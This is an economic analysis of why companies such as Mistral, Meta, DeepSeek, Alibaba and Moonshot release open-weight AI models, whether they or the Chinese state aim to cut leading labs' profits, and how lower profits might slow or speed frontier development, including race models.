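Mistral makes money from products and services built around its models. These include Studio for building applications, Forge for training custom models, the Vibe agent, cloud computing and paid access to the models themselves. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* claims more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and announces €3 billion of new investment at a valuation above €21 billion. Mistral tells customers and investors that nobody should be locked into one supplier's plans, prices or availability. Publishing the weights makes that promise credible, because customers can stop buying Mistral's services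 and keep using the model.

Mistral gives customers an alternative to American model developers, but it still depends on an American chip maker. It trained Large 4 in its own European data centers, using 3,800 Nvidia chips, and will offer a version that it runs entirely under European law. Nvidia and several American investment firms are also shareholders in Mistral.

### How strong the evidence of rent denial is

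The leaders' lost profit looks like a welcome side effect for Meta. Time reported in 2024 that Meta's open strategy had put competitors under financial pressure, and Meta gains when companies that bid against it for researchers and chips have less money. Zuckerberg also opposes banning Chinese models (The Next Web, 2026), although a ban would remove the strongest competitors to Meta's own open models. His position would suit a company that benefits from cheap models in general, but the reason he gives is that a ban wouldn't work. The evidence that Meta released its models to hurt the leaders is weak. The documents disclosed in *Kadrey* discuss Meta's own revenue, but the plaintiffs wanted proof that Meta profited from their books and had no reason to look for plans against OpenAI. Meta's fees for large hosts and its six months of closed models count more against that motive.

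Mistral probably isn't trying to lower the leaders' prices and has little reason to want them lower. Suppose it earns €100 million from selling model access and spends €60 million on serving it. If the leaders cut their prices by 20% and Mistral has to follow, its margin falls from €40 million to €20 million. Mistral gains when a bank switches to it from OpenAI, but it would prefer OpenAI's prices to stay high. Evidence of an internal plan to drive down the leaders' prices would change this judgment, but Mistral's public statements and products suggest that it wants the leaders' customers.

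## Chinese developers and the Chinese state

Chinese companies publish the free models that come closest to the American leaders' best, so their motives matter more for the leaders' prices than Mistral's do. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot run different businesses and gain different things from releasing models openly, and the Chinese government's interests differ from all of theirs. Observers nevertheless often describe the companies and the government as one actor with one plan.

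### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in steps before answering, on 20 January 2025. Its MIT License lets any host sell the model without paying DeepSeek. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that the license for V3, released a month earlier, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek therefore attached fewer conditions to the stronger model. Nvidia then had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history.

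*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy 2026), a paper from the Indian research center Takshashila, quotes at length from a 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang said secrecy protects a developer only for a while, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said contributing to it earned the company respect. He put reaching the technical frontier and helping the whole field develop ahead of making a quick profit.

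If a lead disappears quickly, a closed model earns little, so its developer gives up little by publishing it. Publishing also brings respect, which helps a laboratory hire researchers. Neither reason for publishing depends on OpenAI earning less. DeepSeek could also wait for income because the hedge fund High-Flyer had created and financed it.

The government had little to do with R1. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with little direct state support, if any. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. Government agencies adopted DeepSeek's models later, and at least 72 local agencies were using versions of them by March 2025.

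A developer that wanted to cut the leaders' monopoly profits would also choose R1's license, so the license alone doesn't show DeepSeek's motive. DeepSeek raised its API prices in August 2026, which suggests that it now wants more income from its models.

### Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and companies that build on its free Qwen models may rent its machines to run them. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has publicly given this as a reason for open release. Kotasthane and colleagues quote him as saying that open source would increase demand for AI and the computing behind it. In 2026 he contrasted pure model developers, which struggle to make money from open source, with companies like Alibaba and Google, which also sell cloud services and applications.

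Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of the growth to developers who run Qwen on Alibaba's cloud, but the figure also includes revenue from customers who came for other reasons.

A cloud business captures only part of the demand that a free model creates, because customers can run the model elsewhere. Suppose customers spend $1 billion on computing for an open Qwen model, and Alibaba's cloud gets 30% of that at a 20% profit margin. Alibaba would earn $60 million. If it kept the model closed, customers would have to use its cloud, and it would earn $80 million at the same margin even if total spending fell to $400 million.

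That calculation may explain why Alibaba long published the weights of its smaller models but sold access to the largest ones only through its cloud. It kept its first trillion-parameter model closed in September 2025. In early 2026 it launched three more closed models within a week, according to Hwang, citing the South China Morning Post. They included Qwen3.6-Plus, for programming, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video. Alibaba had published the weights of the previous Omni model.

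Alibaba changed course in the summer, promising to open its new flagship model a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that Alibaba published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August, its first open release of a Max-class model.

K3 is the most likely reason for the change. A closed Qwen3.8-Max would have had to compete with a free and possibly better model, so Alibaba gave up less income by opening it than it would have in the spring. Keeping it closed might also have driven developers to Moonshot. If Alibaba had only wanted American prices to fall, it could have relied on K3 to lower them, especially since it owns part of Moonshot.

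Alibaba still hoped to earn money from the release. Yicai reported that the company planned to require a separate agreement from commercial users with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, and that the revenue share was under discussion.

The success of free Chinese models led Baidu to release its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. Chinese consumers are also less willing to pay for software, so a company that sells mainly in China gives up less income by opening its models.

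### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that requests in the first 48 hours nearly exhausted Moonshot's computing capacity. The company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and reserved capacity for existing subscribers, although its API stayed open.

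For eleven days, Moonshot was the model's only seller and couldn't meet demand. It published the weights on the promised day, and Willison found seven hosts already offering the model through OpenRouter.

Bank of America analysts called K3's price the highest yet for a Chinese model (cited in O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*). At $15 per million output tokens, it was still far below the $50 that Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

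Investors reacted as if K3 threatened Chinese competitors most. Fortune (2026) reports that shares in Z.ai, which also publishes its models, fell almost 30%. Shares in SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%. The comparison is rough because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares at the time and technology stocks were already falling. But Moonshot and Z.ai compete for the same developers, and a free model takes more business from a laggard that sells something similar than from a leader with a better product.

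Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, has talked about openness more bluntly than Liang. In March 2024, when Moonshot's own model was closed, he said that a developer with a leading model would probably be irrational to publish it. Laggards, he said, might publish theirs "to stir things up", since their models had no value if they stayed closed. Of the founders' remarks that Kotasthane and colleagues collect, this comes closest to describing a spoiler. But Yang was talking about other companies, and his point about closed models is that a laggard has little to lose.

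Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted so few users that the company decided to open later generations. In August 2025, after releasing Kimi K2, Yang said openness was partly a belief and partly a market maneuver. He said openness didn't improve the base model but helped Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that trains K2 to do legal work.

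Moonshot's sales are tiny compared with the leaders'. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) puts Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June, less than Anthropic took in every three days that quarter. Rent denial therefore looks cheap. If K3 cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, Anthropic would lose about $460 million a year, more than Moonshot's entire sales. But Moonshot would gain only a small part of what Anthropic lost.

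Attention was worth much more to Moonshot. In July investors were discussing a valuation of more than $30 billion. By early September the figure was $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), and Moonshot had filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong. A closed K3 would also have impressed investors, but if openness accounted for 2% of the roughly $20 billion increase, it added about $400 million to the company's value.

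### A license that earns money

K2's license required only that very large products display the model's name. K3's license also requires a separate agreement for hosts with more than $20 million in revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the limit, so a cloud company can't avoid it by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary. Companies can use K3 internally without an agreement.

Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three American cloud companies' revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage in late August, and the parties still had to settle how to divide the revenue, who could see customers' data and how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies.

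Moonshot's share raises the lowest price that hosts can charge, as Meta's did with Llama. Suppose a task costs 70 cents to serve, and a leader's better model is worth 50 cents more to the customer. The table shows how Moonshot's share would affect the prices of both models if hosts competed until they only broke even.

| Moonshot's share of host revenue | Hosts' lowest price | Moonshot's fee per task | Highest price for the leader's model |
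|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.70 | $0.00 | $1.20 |
| 10% | $0.78 | $0.08 | $1.28 |
| 30% | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.50 |

For each cent Moonshot collects per task, the leader can charge a cent more. A developer that wanted only to reduce the leader's monopoly profit would collect nothing and let hosts sell the model without permission, as DeepSeek did with R1. Moonshot's license also lets it refuse an agreement with a host that plans to undercut Moonshot.

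Moonshot could charge these fees and still want to reduce the leaders' profits. Even with a 30% share, K3 limits what a leader can charge, and the income could pay for a stronger free model later. But to earn that income, Moonshot signed contracts with American hosts, and Interconnected explains that these give the US government a clearer legal basis for restricting K3 than a simple download would. A company that cared most about reaching the leaders' customers would have avoided that risk.

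### Scarce chips and wary customers

Moonshot may also release its models openly because it is short of computing power. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying the company lacked the "luxury to simply scale up compute". American export controls had limited its access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing a model gives its developer access to computing capacity that other companies have built.

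Suppose customers want 300 million K3 tasks a month at $1 each, but Moonshot can serve only 100 million. If it keeps the model to itself, it takes in $100 million a month. If it publishes the model and other hosts serve the remaining 200 million tasks, paying Moonshot 30% of their revenue, it receives another $60 million without buying more chips. If serving a task costs Moonshot 70 cents, it also loses no profit when one of its own customers moves to a paying host, because it earns 30 cents per task either way.

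Kotasthane and colleagues reject a shortage of computing power as a main cause of open release. They argue that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity, and that Alibaba publishes more models than anyone else in China although it has the most computing power. The first argument is weak for Moonshot, which had to turn customers away in July 2026 even if other companies had spare capacity. The second doesn't account for the fact that Alibaba kept its largest models for its own cloud until August, as a company with enough machines to serve them would.

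A shortage of chips explains why Moonshot needed other hosts, but not why it published K3's weights, since it could have licensed a closed K3 to Microsoft or Amazon, as Mistral did with its first Large model. Publishing the weights also lets Moonshot reach customers who distrust Chinese services. A bank that won't send confidential data to a company in Beijing can run K3 on its own machines, or use an American host and check that the weights match the published ones. Moonshot loses no income when such customers use another host, because they would never have bought from Moonshot directly.

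### What the Chinese state has said and paid for

The Chinese government supported open technology long before K3. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) traces this support to the national AI plan of 2017. The five-year plan of 2021 and the AI+ Initiative of August 2025 continued it. Luong explains that China had started late and was short of computing power, and its government wanted AI to spread widely without making the country dependent on foreign software.

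Much of the documented financial support would help a closed developer too.

| Measure | Size | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Power discounts in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Up to 50% | Data centers for training and running AI |
| Provincial computing vouchers | 20% to 50% of cloud costs | Training models |
| Third national chip fund (2024) | $47.5 billion | Semiconductors |
| Spending by governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou | Millions | Open-source AI |

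Only the last and smallest measure is specifically for open models. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state mostly creates favorable conditions for open developers and rarely subsidizes them directly. None of these measures clearly pays a company to publish a model it would otherwise sell, which a government would have to do if it wanted to spoil the leaders' market.

The state also has a small financial interest in Moonshot's success through China Mobile, a state-owned company that invested in Moonshot's funding round of more than $2 billion in May 2026. China Mobile therefore benefits when Moonshot charges fees.

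Official statements present openness as a way to share technology. Premier Li told the World Economic Forum in mid-2025 that China's innovation was open and that the country would share its technology. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that July, calls AI an international public good.

President Xi Jinping went further when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and warning against a "new historical injustice in AI". *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xinhua's official summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), puts support for open source under a heading about cooperation and innovation. Interconnects read the speech as a direct commitment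 to open source and took it to mean that Beijing saw no serious danger in publishing current models.

Xi also said that AI shouldn't be a "solo performance by any single country". That is an objection to American dominance, which includes American companies' monopoly profits. But he proposed cooperation and wider access as the remedy, and neither requires OpenAI or Anthropic to earn less.

Moonshot announced K3 the day before the speech, and O'Brien thinks this was probably not a coincidence. But the timing doesn't show that the government directed the release. Moonshot had a stand at the conference and was preparing to sell shares, so it had its own reasons to launch K3 that week.

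Beijing has a diplomatic reason to welcome free models, whatever their effect on prices or on the margins of companies such as Anthropic. At the conference, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Beijing has also offered developing countries 5,000 training opportunities. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to shape global AI rules would make little progress without widely used models. To help with this diplomacy, a model has to attract users in countries such as Indonesia or Senegal.

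### The two loops

Luong describes two feedback loops that connect open models with China's industrial strength. In the digital loop, developers download a free model, adapt it and share their versions, and other developers build on those. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face had more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen. Chinese developers also save money by reusing each other's work. For example, DeepSeek trained smaller models based on Qwen to imitate its own R1 model.

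In the physical loop, factories, logistics companies and robot makers use cheap models, and data from their operations improves the next models. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI used data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, which saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Such work needs small, specialized models, so American controls on the most advanced chips do little to stop it.

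The physical loop may be weaker than Luong suggests, because a developer that publishes its weights can't see how others use them. When a factory runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba can use the factory's data to improve its next model only if the factory shares it. Luong acknowledges part of this problem and cites a co-founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The factory can still use the data to improve its own copy of Qwen, which serves Beijing's goal of making industry more productive.

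Neither loop depends on American companies losing revenue. High American prices would even help the digital loop by giving foreign developers more reason to switch to Chinese models. Luong worries that the United States will lose users, industrial data and influence over technical standards, but doesn't present lower profits at OpenAI or Anthropic as Beijing's goal.

### The claim that China wants to undermine American revenue

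Kotasthane and colleagues do include that goal. They give five factors behind China's open models, which they think reinforce one another.

| Factor | What it may explain | Limits of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap training | How developers can afford to publish | Cheap models can also stay closed |
| Prestige and influence | Why officials promote openness | Official praise came after DeepSeek's success |
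| Damage to American revenue | Why a competitor might publish | The evidence comes from businesspeople |
| State-backed capital | How developers survive without profits | It supports closed models as well |
| Sales of cloud services, hardware and energy equipment | Why Alibaba and Chinese exporters benefit | Foreign users can run the models on American chips |

The first and fourth factors explain how China can afford to release models openly. For example, DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, although this figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier models. The other three factors are possible motives.

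They argue that a free model good enough for most work reduces what the leaders can charge. The leaders would then have less money for research, their lead would shrink, and customers would have even less reason to pay extra. The first step agrees with the evidence on prices for easy work, though the loss of revenue so far looks small.

The evidence that anyone intends this is weaker. Kotasthane and colleagues cite Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, who says that Chinese companies share because they can't win with closed models. They also cite Yang's remarks about Moonshot and Kevin Xu of Interconnected, who has described open source as a way to leave competitors without protection and applied the idea to Meta. None of the three speaks for the Chinese government. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and suggest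 that Beijing may be exploiting a trend it didn't start.

The paper also presents Luong's work as evidence of a coherent Chinese doctrine. Luong is more cautious, and in the introduction calls it an open question whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity.

Interconnects offers an explanation based on export policy, which is that Chinese economic officials want the world to adopt Chinese AI first so that the industry can profit later, as happened with cars and solar panels. On this account, Beijing wants Chinese companies to *take over* some of the leaders' profits. Cheap open models can help with that, but so can cheap closed ones, and China would eventually want its companies to charge more.

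### Limits on foreign downloads

The government has also considered making China's best models less open. In early July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their models, including open ones (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported a more specific proposal, under which foreign users might lose the right to download the weights of the most advanced models but could still use them online (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, 2026).

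Such a rule would protect American companies' profits, because foreign hosts couldn't compete to serve the newest Chinese models and customers who distrust Chinese services would have fewer alternatives to the leaders. In the earlier example, where each month of lead is worth $600 million, a six-month delay in publishing weights would be worth up to $3.6 billion to the leader. The gain would be smaller in practice, because Chinese companies would still compete through their own APIs.

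Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028, once three conditions hold: a few large companies dominate Chinese AI, foreign developers depend on Chinese cloud services, and further open releases would do little more to reduce American pricing power. They say only the first was well under way in August 2026. July 2026 would have been an odd time for officials to discuss restrictions if they had mainly wanted to reduce American revenue, because the leading American developers could still charge high prices.

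These were consultations, and different parts of the government may want different things. After the first report and before the second, Xi praised openness. Within a month of the second report, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Alibaba published those of Qwen3.8-Max.

### Verdict on the companies and the state

The three companies probably didn't publish their models mainly to reduce American profits. The case for a research and reputational motive is strongest for DeepSeek, while Alibaba was protecting its cloud business and its position among developers. Moonshot wanted users, investors and access to other companies' machines, and its license shows that it also wanted to be paid. Yang's comment about laggards stirring things up makes it plausible that disruption was a secondary motive for Moonshot. Internal plans to accept lower income in return for lower American prices would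 be much stronger evidence of that motive than his comment.

The Chinese state clearly supports open models, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it does so to deny American companies monopoly profits. The aims of spreading AI through Chinese industry, reducing dependence on foreign technology and gaining influence abroad explain its policies better, and the talks about restricting downloads are evidence that denying those profits isn't a leading aim. This conclusion is less certain than the one about Chinese developers, because Beijing publishes few of its internal deliberations. A subsidy that required developers to release weights abroad soon after each American launch would be a strong reason to revise it.

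## Why lower profits could slow a leader or push it to move faster

Dean Ball of OpenAI expects open releases to slow AI development. In a post on 17 July 2026, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and wrote that they "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, here mainly spending on data centers and chips). Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* (2026) reprints the post in full.

Ball was talking about how fast the best models improve. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball accepted that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do. But he argued that companies lose their reason to spend billions on training if a free model soon matches each model they train. Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, replied that using AI to solve real problems is also a form of acceleration. Chilson's reply is a fair objection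 to the word "decelerationist", but it doesn't answer Ball's claim about investment.

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared Ball to a taco company warning about a new brand of taco. OpenAI would benefit if policymakers accepted Ball's argument, but Mowshowitz says Ball held similar views before he worked at OpenAI.

### Less profit and less investment

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, describes two ways open models could slow the leaders. The leaders would have less profit to reinvest in future models. Investors would also expect them to be worth less in the long run, so raising money would become harder.

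Suppose a leader needs $30 billion for its next model. It makes $10 billion a year in profit, and investors value it at 20 times that, or $200 billion including the new money. It can pay $10 billion itself and raise the other $20 billion by selling 10% of the company. If a free model halves its profit, its valuation falls to $100 billion at the same multiple, and it has to sell 25% of the company to raise the remaining $25 billion.

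Profits fall only as customers leave or negotiate lower prices, whereas a valuation can fall on the day a laggard announces its model. A leader could therefore have trouble raising money before it has lost any sales.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition reduces both the reward for innovation and the money available to pay for it. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) points out that the second argument assumes imperfect financial markets. Otherwise a firm with a profitable idea could borrow, or sell a stake to a venture capitalist. If investors expect the next model to earn back its cost, they should fund it even when the current one earns little. A free rival's effect on the leader's pace therefore depends in large part on how it changes the reward for building the next model.

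### A larger gain from a smaller profit

Suppose a leader makes $10 billion a year in profit with its current model and would make $12 billion with the next one. Advancing adds only $2 billion, because the new model mostly replaces sales of the old one. A laggard then releases a free model that matches the leader's current one. The leader's profit drops to $2 billion a year, but it could still make $9 billion with a better model that customers can't get for free. Advancing would now add $7 billion, even though the leader has lost 80% of its profit.

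| Situation (billions of dollars a year) | Profit with current model | Profit with next model | Gain from advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free rival | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Free rival matches the current model | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Free rival takes easy work from both models | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Free rival nearly matches the next model too | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The leader's gain from releasing its next model rises only if the free model takes more profit from its current model than from the next one. Mowshowitz gives some reason to expect this. He writes that, for a large share of his use, he would pay ten times the price of GPT-5.5 or Opus for Fable or Sol. If many customers feel the same way, a free model equal to GPT-5.5 would leave the leader most of the profit from a better one.

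The first row illustrates the replacement effect, which comes from Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a monopolist gains less from an innovation because it already earns a monopoly profit. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) describes the motive in the second row as "escaping competition" and predicts that it will be strongest among firms with similar technology. A lagging firm has little current profit to lose, so competition mainly reduces what it could earn by catching up. A free model may therefore discourage closed laggards while spurring the leader.

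Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by an industry's average profit margin after capital costs, with lower margins meaning more competition. In their fitted curve, innovation rises with competition until margins fall to about 5%, then declines. Compared with that peak, innovation is about 36% lower at a margin of 10% and 31% lower at a margin of 1%. The curve kept its shape when they used privatizations, European trade reforms and antitrust rulings to isolate the effect of competition.

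Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026 would put it on the side of the curve where more competition encourages innovation. The comparison is very loose, because the curve describes whole industries and many AI developers lose money. The study also covered cars, steel and textiles, where competitors couldn't download the leader's product or anything close to it.

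Griffith and Van Reenen also describe their earlier British research with Richard Blundell, which found that industries with more competition innovated more, but that within an industry, firms with larger market shares innovated more. Each innovation also raised those firms' stock market value by more. One explanation is that a dominant firm has more to lose if a competitor innovates first. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, so they have this reason to keep advancing with or without open models.

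### How long the lead has to last

The leader collects its extra $7 billion a year only until a free model matches the new one. The lead it needs to recover its costs is

months of lead needed = 12 × cost of the next model ÷ yearly gain from advancing

If the next model costs $4 billion, the lead has to last about seven months (12 × 4 ÷ 7).

| Months before a free match | Extra profit (billions) | Extra profit minus cost (billions) |
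|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.2 | −$2.8 |
| 4 | $2.3 | −$1.7 |
| 7 | $4.1 | $0.1 |
| 12 | $7.0 | $3.0 |

Faster catch-up therefore discourages a leader from innovating instead of pushing it to innovate. In the extreme case that Griffith and Van Reenen describe, competitors copy an innovation instantly, so nobody has a reason to pay for research.

In this example, recent leads would be too short to recover the model's cost. No open model matched Fable 5.1's level of ability for 64 days on the index that Raschka used, and Epoch AI put the average lag for 2026 at four months. But the example's costs and profits are invented, and the result depends on their ratio. A four-month lead is long enough if the model costs less than a third of the extra profit it would earn in a year.

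The calculation also assumes that a leader that stands still keeps earning $2 billion a year. Suppose instead that a free model will reach the next level in six months whatever the leader does, after which the leader's old model earns nothing. Over a year, standing still brings in $1 billion. Advancing brings in $4.5 billion while the leader is ahead and $1 billion afterwards, for a total of $5.5 billion. The extra $4.5 billion covers the $4 billion cost of advancing, whereas a six-month lead was too short to do so under the earlier assumption.

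This threat is weaker if the laggard depends on distillation, because it can't distill a better model that the leader never releases. The leader can then pause more safely, provided no other closed developer moves ahead. Ball's argument therefore applies best to laggards that copy quickly and do little research of their own.

A leader can also gain selling time by releasing its model sooner. *Moonshot's Red Queen* suggests that an open model may now match a leader's about five months after the leader finishes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic finished pretraining Mythos in February 2026 and released Fable 5 in June. In the example, a similar delay of about four months would leave one month of sales before the match, worth about $0.6 billion in extra profit, compared with $2.9 billion for an immediate release. Neither amount covers the $4 billion cost. But once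 the leader has spent that money, it has a strong reason to release early and recover as much as it can, even if it then invests less in its next model.

### Is Ball's position contradictory?

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues against Ball that free models are ordinary competition whether or not customers switch to them. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones pose little threat to the leaders, and if customers switch, they have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price.

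The length of the lead explains much of the apparent contradiction. Customers may value a new model at far more than it costs to build, but the leader can charge for its advantage only until a free model catches up. With a four-month lead, the leader in the example would refuse to spend $4 billion on a model that could earn an extra $7 billion in a year. Governments grant patents partly to prevent this problem. Customers who switch to a free model show that today's lead isn't worth its price to them, but their choice is weak evidence of how much they would value the next advance.

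Stout has a stronger case that competition need not end investment. K3 was a poor substitute for the leaders' models on some of the hardest tasks, so the leaders could still earn a good return on that work.

### Shared research and the cost of the next model

Several people who replied to Ball argued that openness speeds up research. The developer Krish Ray suggested that distributing capable AI widely might be the best way to accelerate progress, and onusoz (2026) mocked the idea that sharing knowledge and science openly could slow it. According to Chizhik, Ball conceded the short-term benefit but not the long-term effect on investment.

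Researchers build on each other's published methods. "Gated Delta Networks", a paper from late 2024, introduced a model design that handles long texts more efficiently. By mid-2026, Interconnects had found related designs in Moonshot's K3 and Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot says K3's new design and training methods together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2. If shared research cut the cost of the leader's next model from $4 billion to $3 billion, the lead it needs would fall from about seven months to five.

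The leaders may not save much, because they already know many of the techniques that laggards publish. Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that only about 10% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from innovations that Western leaders didn't already have. A laggard can also publish its methods and keep its weights closed. Other researchers would learn from them, but hosts couldn't sell the model in competition with the leader.

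Mowshowitz thinks open releases have historically helped others catch up, and he sees a straightforward case that they also speed up development of the best models. But he agrees with Ball that they reduce the financial reward for innovation. He expects that reduction to outweigh the speedup if the leaders had to publish their own best models, which is a much more extreme case than competition from laggards.

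### Who pays for training

Losing current profit matters most to a company that pays for research out of its own earnings, but OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on outside money. The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, reports that in July OpenAI raised its computing plan for 2030 to $750 billion, about 15 times its annualized revenue in November. Current profits can't pay for a plan of that size, so investors' expectations matter more.

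Suppliers can also help pay. In the same week, Anthropic agreed to use two gigawatts of chips from AMD, and AMD agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $5 billion. AMD profits when Anthropic needs more chips, so it has a reason to support the company even if competition keeps Anthropic's margins thin. But AMD will eventually want to be paid for those chips, so it can't ignore Anthropic's prospects.

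A parent company can support its AI laboratory with income from its other businesses. Google Cloud earned $8.8 billion in operating income in the quarter that Alphabet, Google's parent, reported in July. But Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $44.9 billion, more than its operations brought in, and its shares fell. Google's research depends less on model sales than OpenAI's does, but Alphabet's shareholders can still press the company to spend less.

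A state could pay for training without expecting a profit, which would weaken the economic deterrent Ball describes. Ball thinks that if open models dominated, one probable outcome is that governments would provide AI as public infrastructure, a future he calls a "dystopian hellscape". He recalls that when he worked in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data center, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. Stout replies that the state doesn't have to provide public goods, since private companies and individuals already supply open-source software.

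### Reasons to lead other than selling access

A company can profit from giving away technology if doing so helps sell its other products. Stout's example is Linux, a free operating system that became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. *Open-source communism* compares model weights to programming languages such as Google's Dart, which Google values for what developers build with them. Mowshowitz doubts that this works at the current scale of AI investment. Google can treat a programming language as a minor expense, but training a leading model costs too much for that.

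The leaders have other sources of income. Anthropic and OpenAI sell applications, help other companies adopt AI and are investing in cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to *Moonshot's Red Queen*. These lines of business can stay profitable when model prices fall, which protects the leaders' income and valuations.

A company that wants AI for its other products can wait for a free model. Suppose a better model would add $6 billion a year to the profits of a company's search and advertising business. The company can train one for $4 billion now or use a free equivalent in four months. Training its own model would bring the gain four months sooner, which is worth only $2 billion. A company's other businesses can pay for its research, but they justify the expense only if being first is worth the cost.

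Being first matters more if the company can use the model to speed up its own research, as OpenAI and Anthropic can with internal models stronger than the ones they sell. The free release of an equally capable model reduces this benefit much less than it reduces sales, because the leader may already have used its own model to build a successor.

### Selling more at a lower margin

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that the leaders can make up for lower prices by selling more, but this depends on the cost of training. When training used more computing power than serving customers did, a leader needed high prices to pay for its next model. Thompson expects training costs to keep rising steeply, but sales to customers to grow much faster.

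Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* cites a Deloitte forecast that running models will take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023. If training takes the rest and computing costs the same for both, each dollar spent on serving customers in 2023 had to bring in an extra $2 to cover training. In 2026 it would have to bring in only an extra 50 cents, so a developer could charge half as much and still cover both. A leader probably needs a higher margin than this, because the forecast covers the whole industry, including hosts that train no models.

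A leader that cuts its price sharply still has to sell much more to earn the same profit. In the earlier example, halving the price lowers the margin from $6 to $1 per million tokens, so the leader has to sell six times as many tokens. Anthropic's price cuts in the third quarter were much smaller, and growth in use and other factors easily outweighed them.

Serving six times as many tokens also takes about six times as many chips, unless the model comes to need less computing power per token. While computing power is scarce, a leader that sells more tokens to pay for its next model may have to take chips away from training that model.

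## Prize size and capability gap in formal models of AI races

Race models account for rivals' responses, which the profit calculation for a single leader leaves out. In these models, several developers each decide how hard to push based on what they expect the others to do. A leader that slows down after an open release may lose its place to another closed developer, and a laggard that starts from a free AI model may try harder because it now has a realistic chance of winning.

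In a formal model of an AI race, an open release shrinks the prize, because the winner can't charge as much for a system that is only a little better than a free one. It also narrows the capability gap between the leader and developers that were behind the releasing laggard, because they can start from the published weights. A smaller prize generally weakens the reason to race, but a smaller gap can make a race either more or less intense.

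### A contest for a smaller prize

Suppose a leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth V to whichever of them wins. Each decides how much effort to spend, and the leader's effort counts a times as much as the laggard's:

leader's chance of winning = a × leader's effort ÷ (a × leader's effort + laggard's effort)

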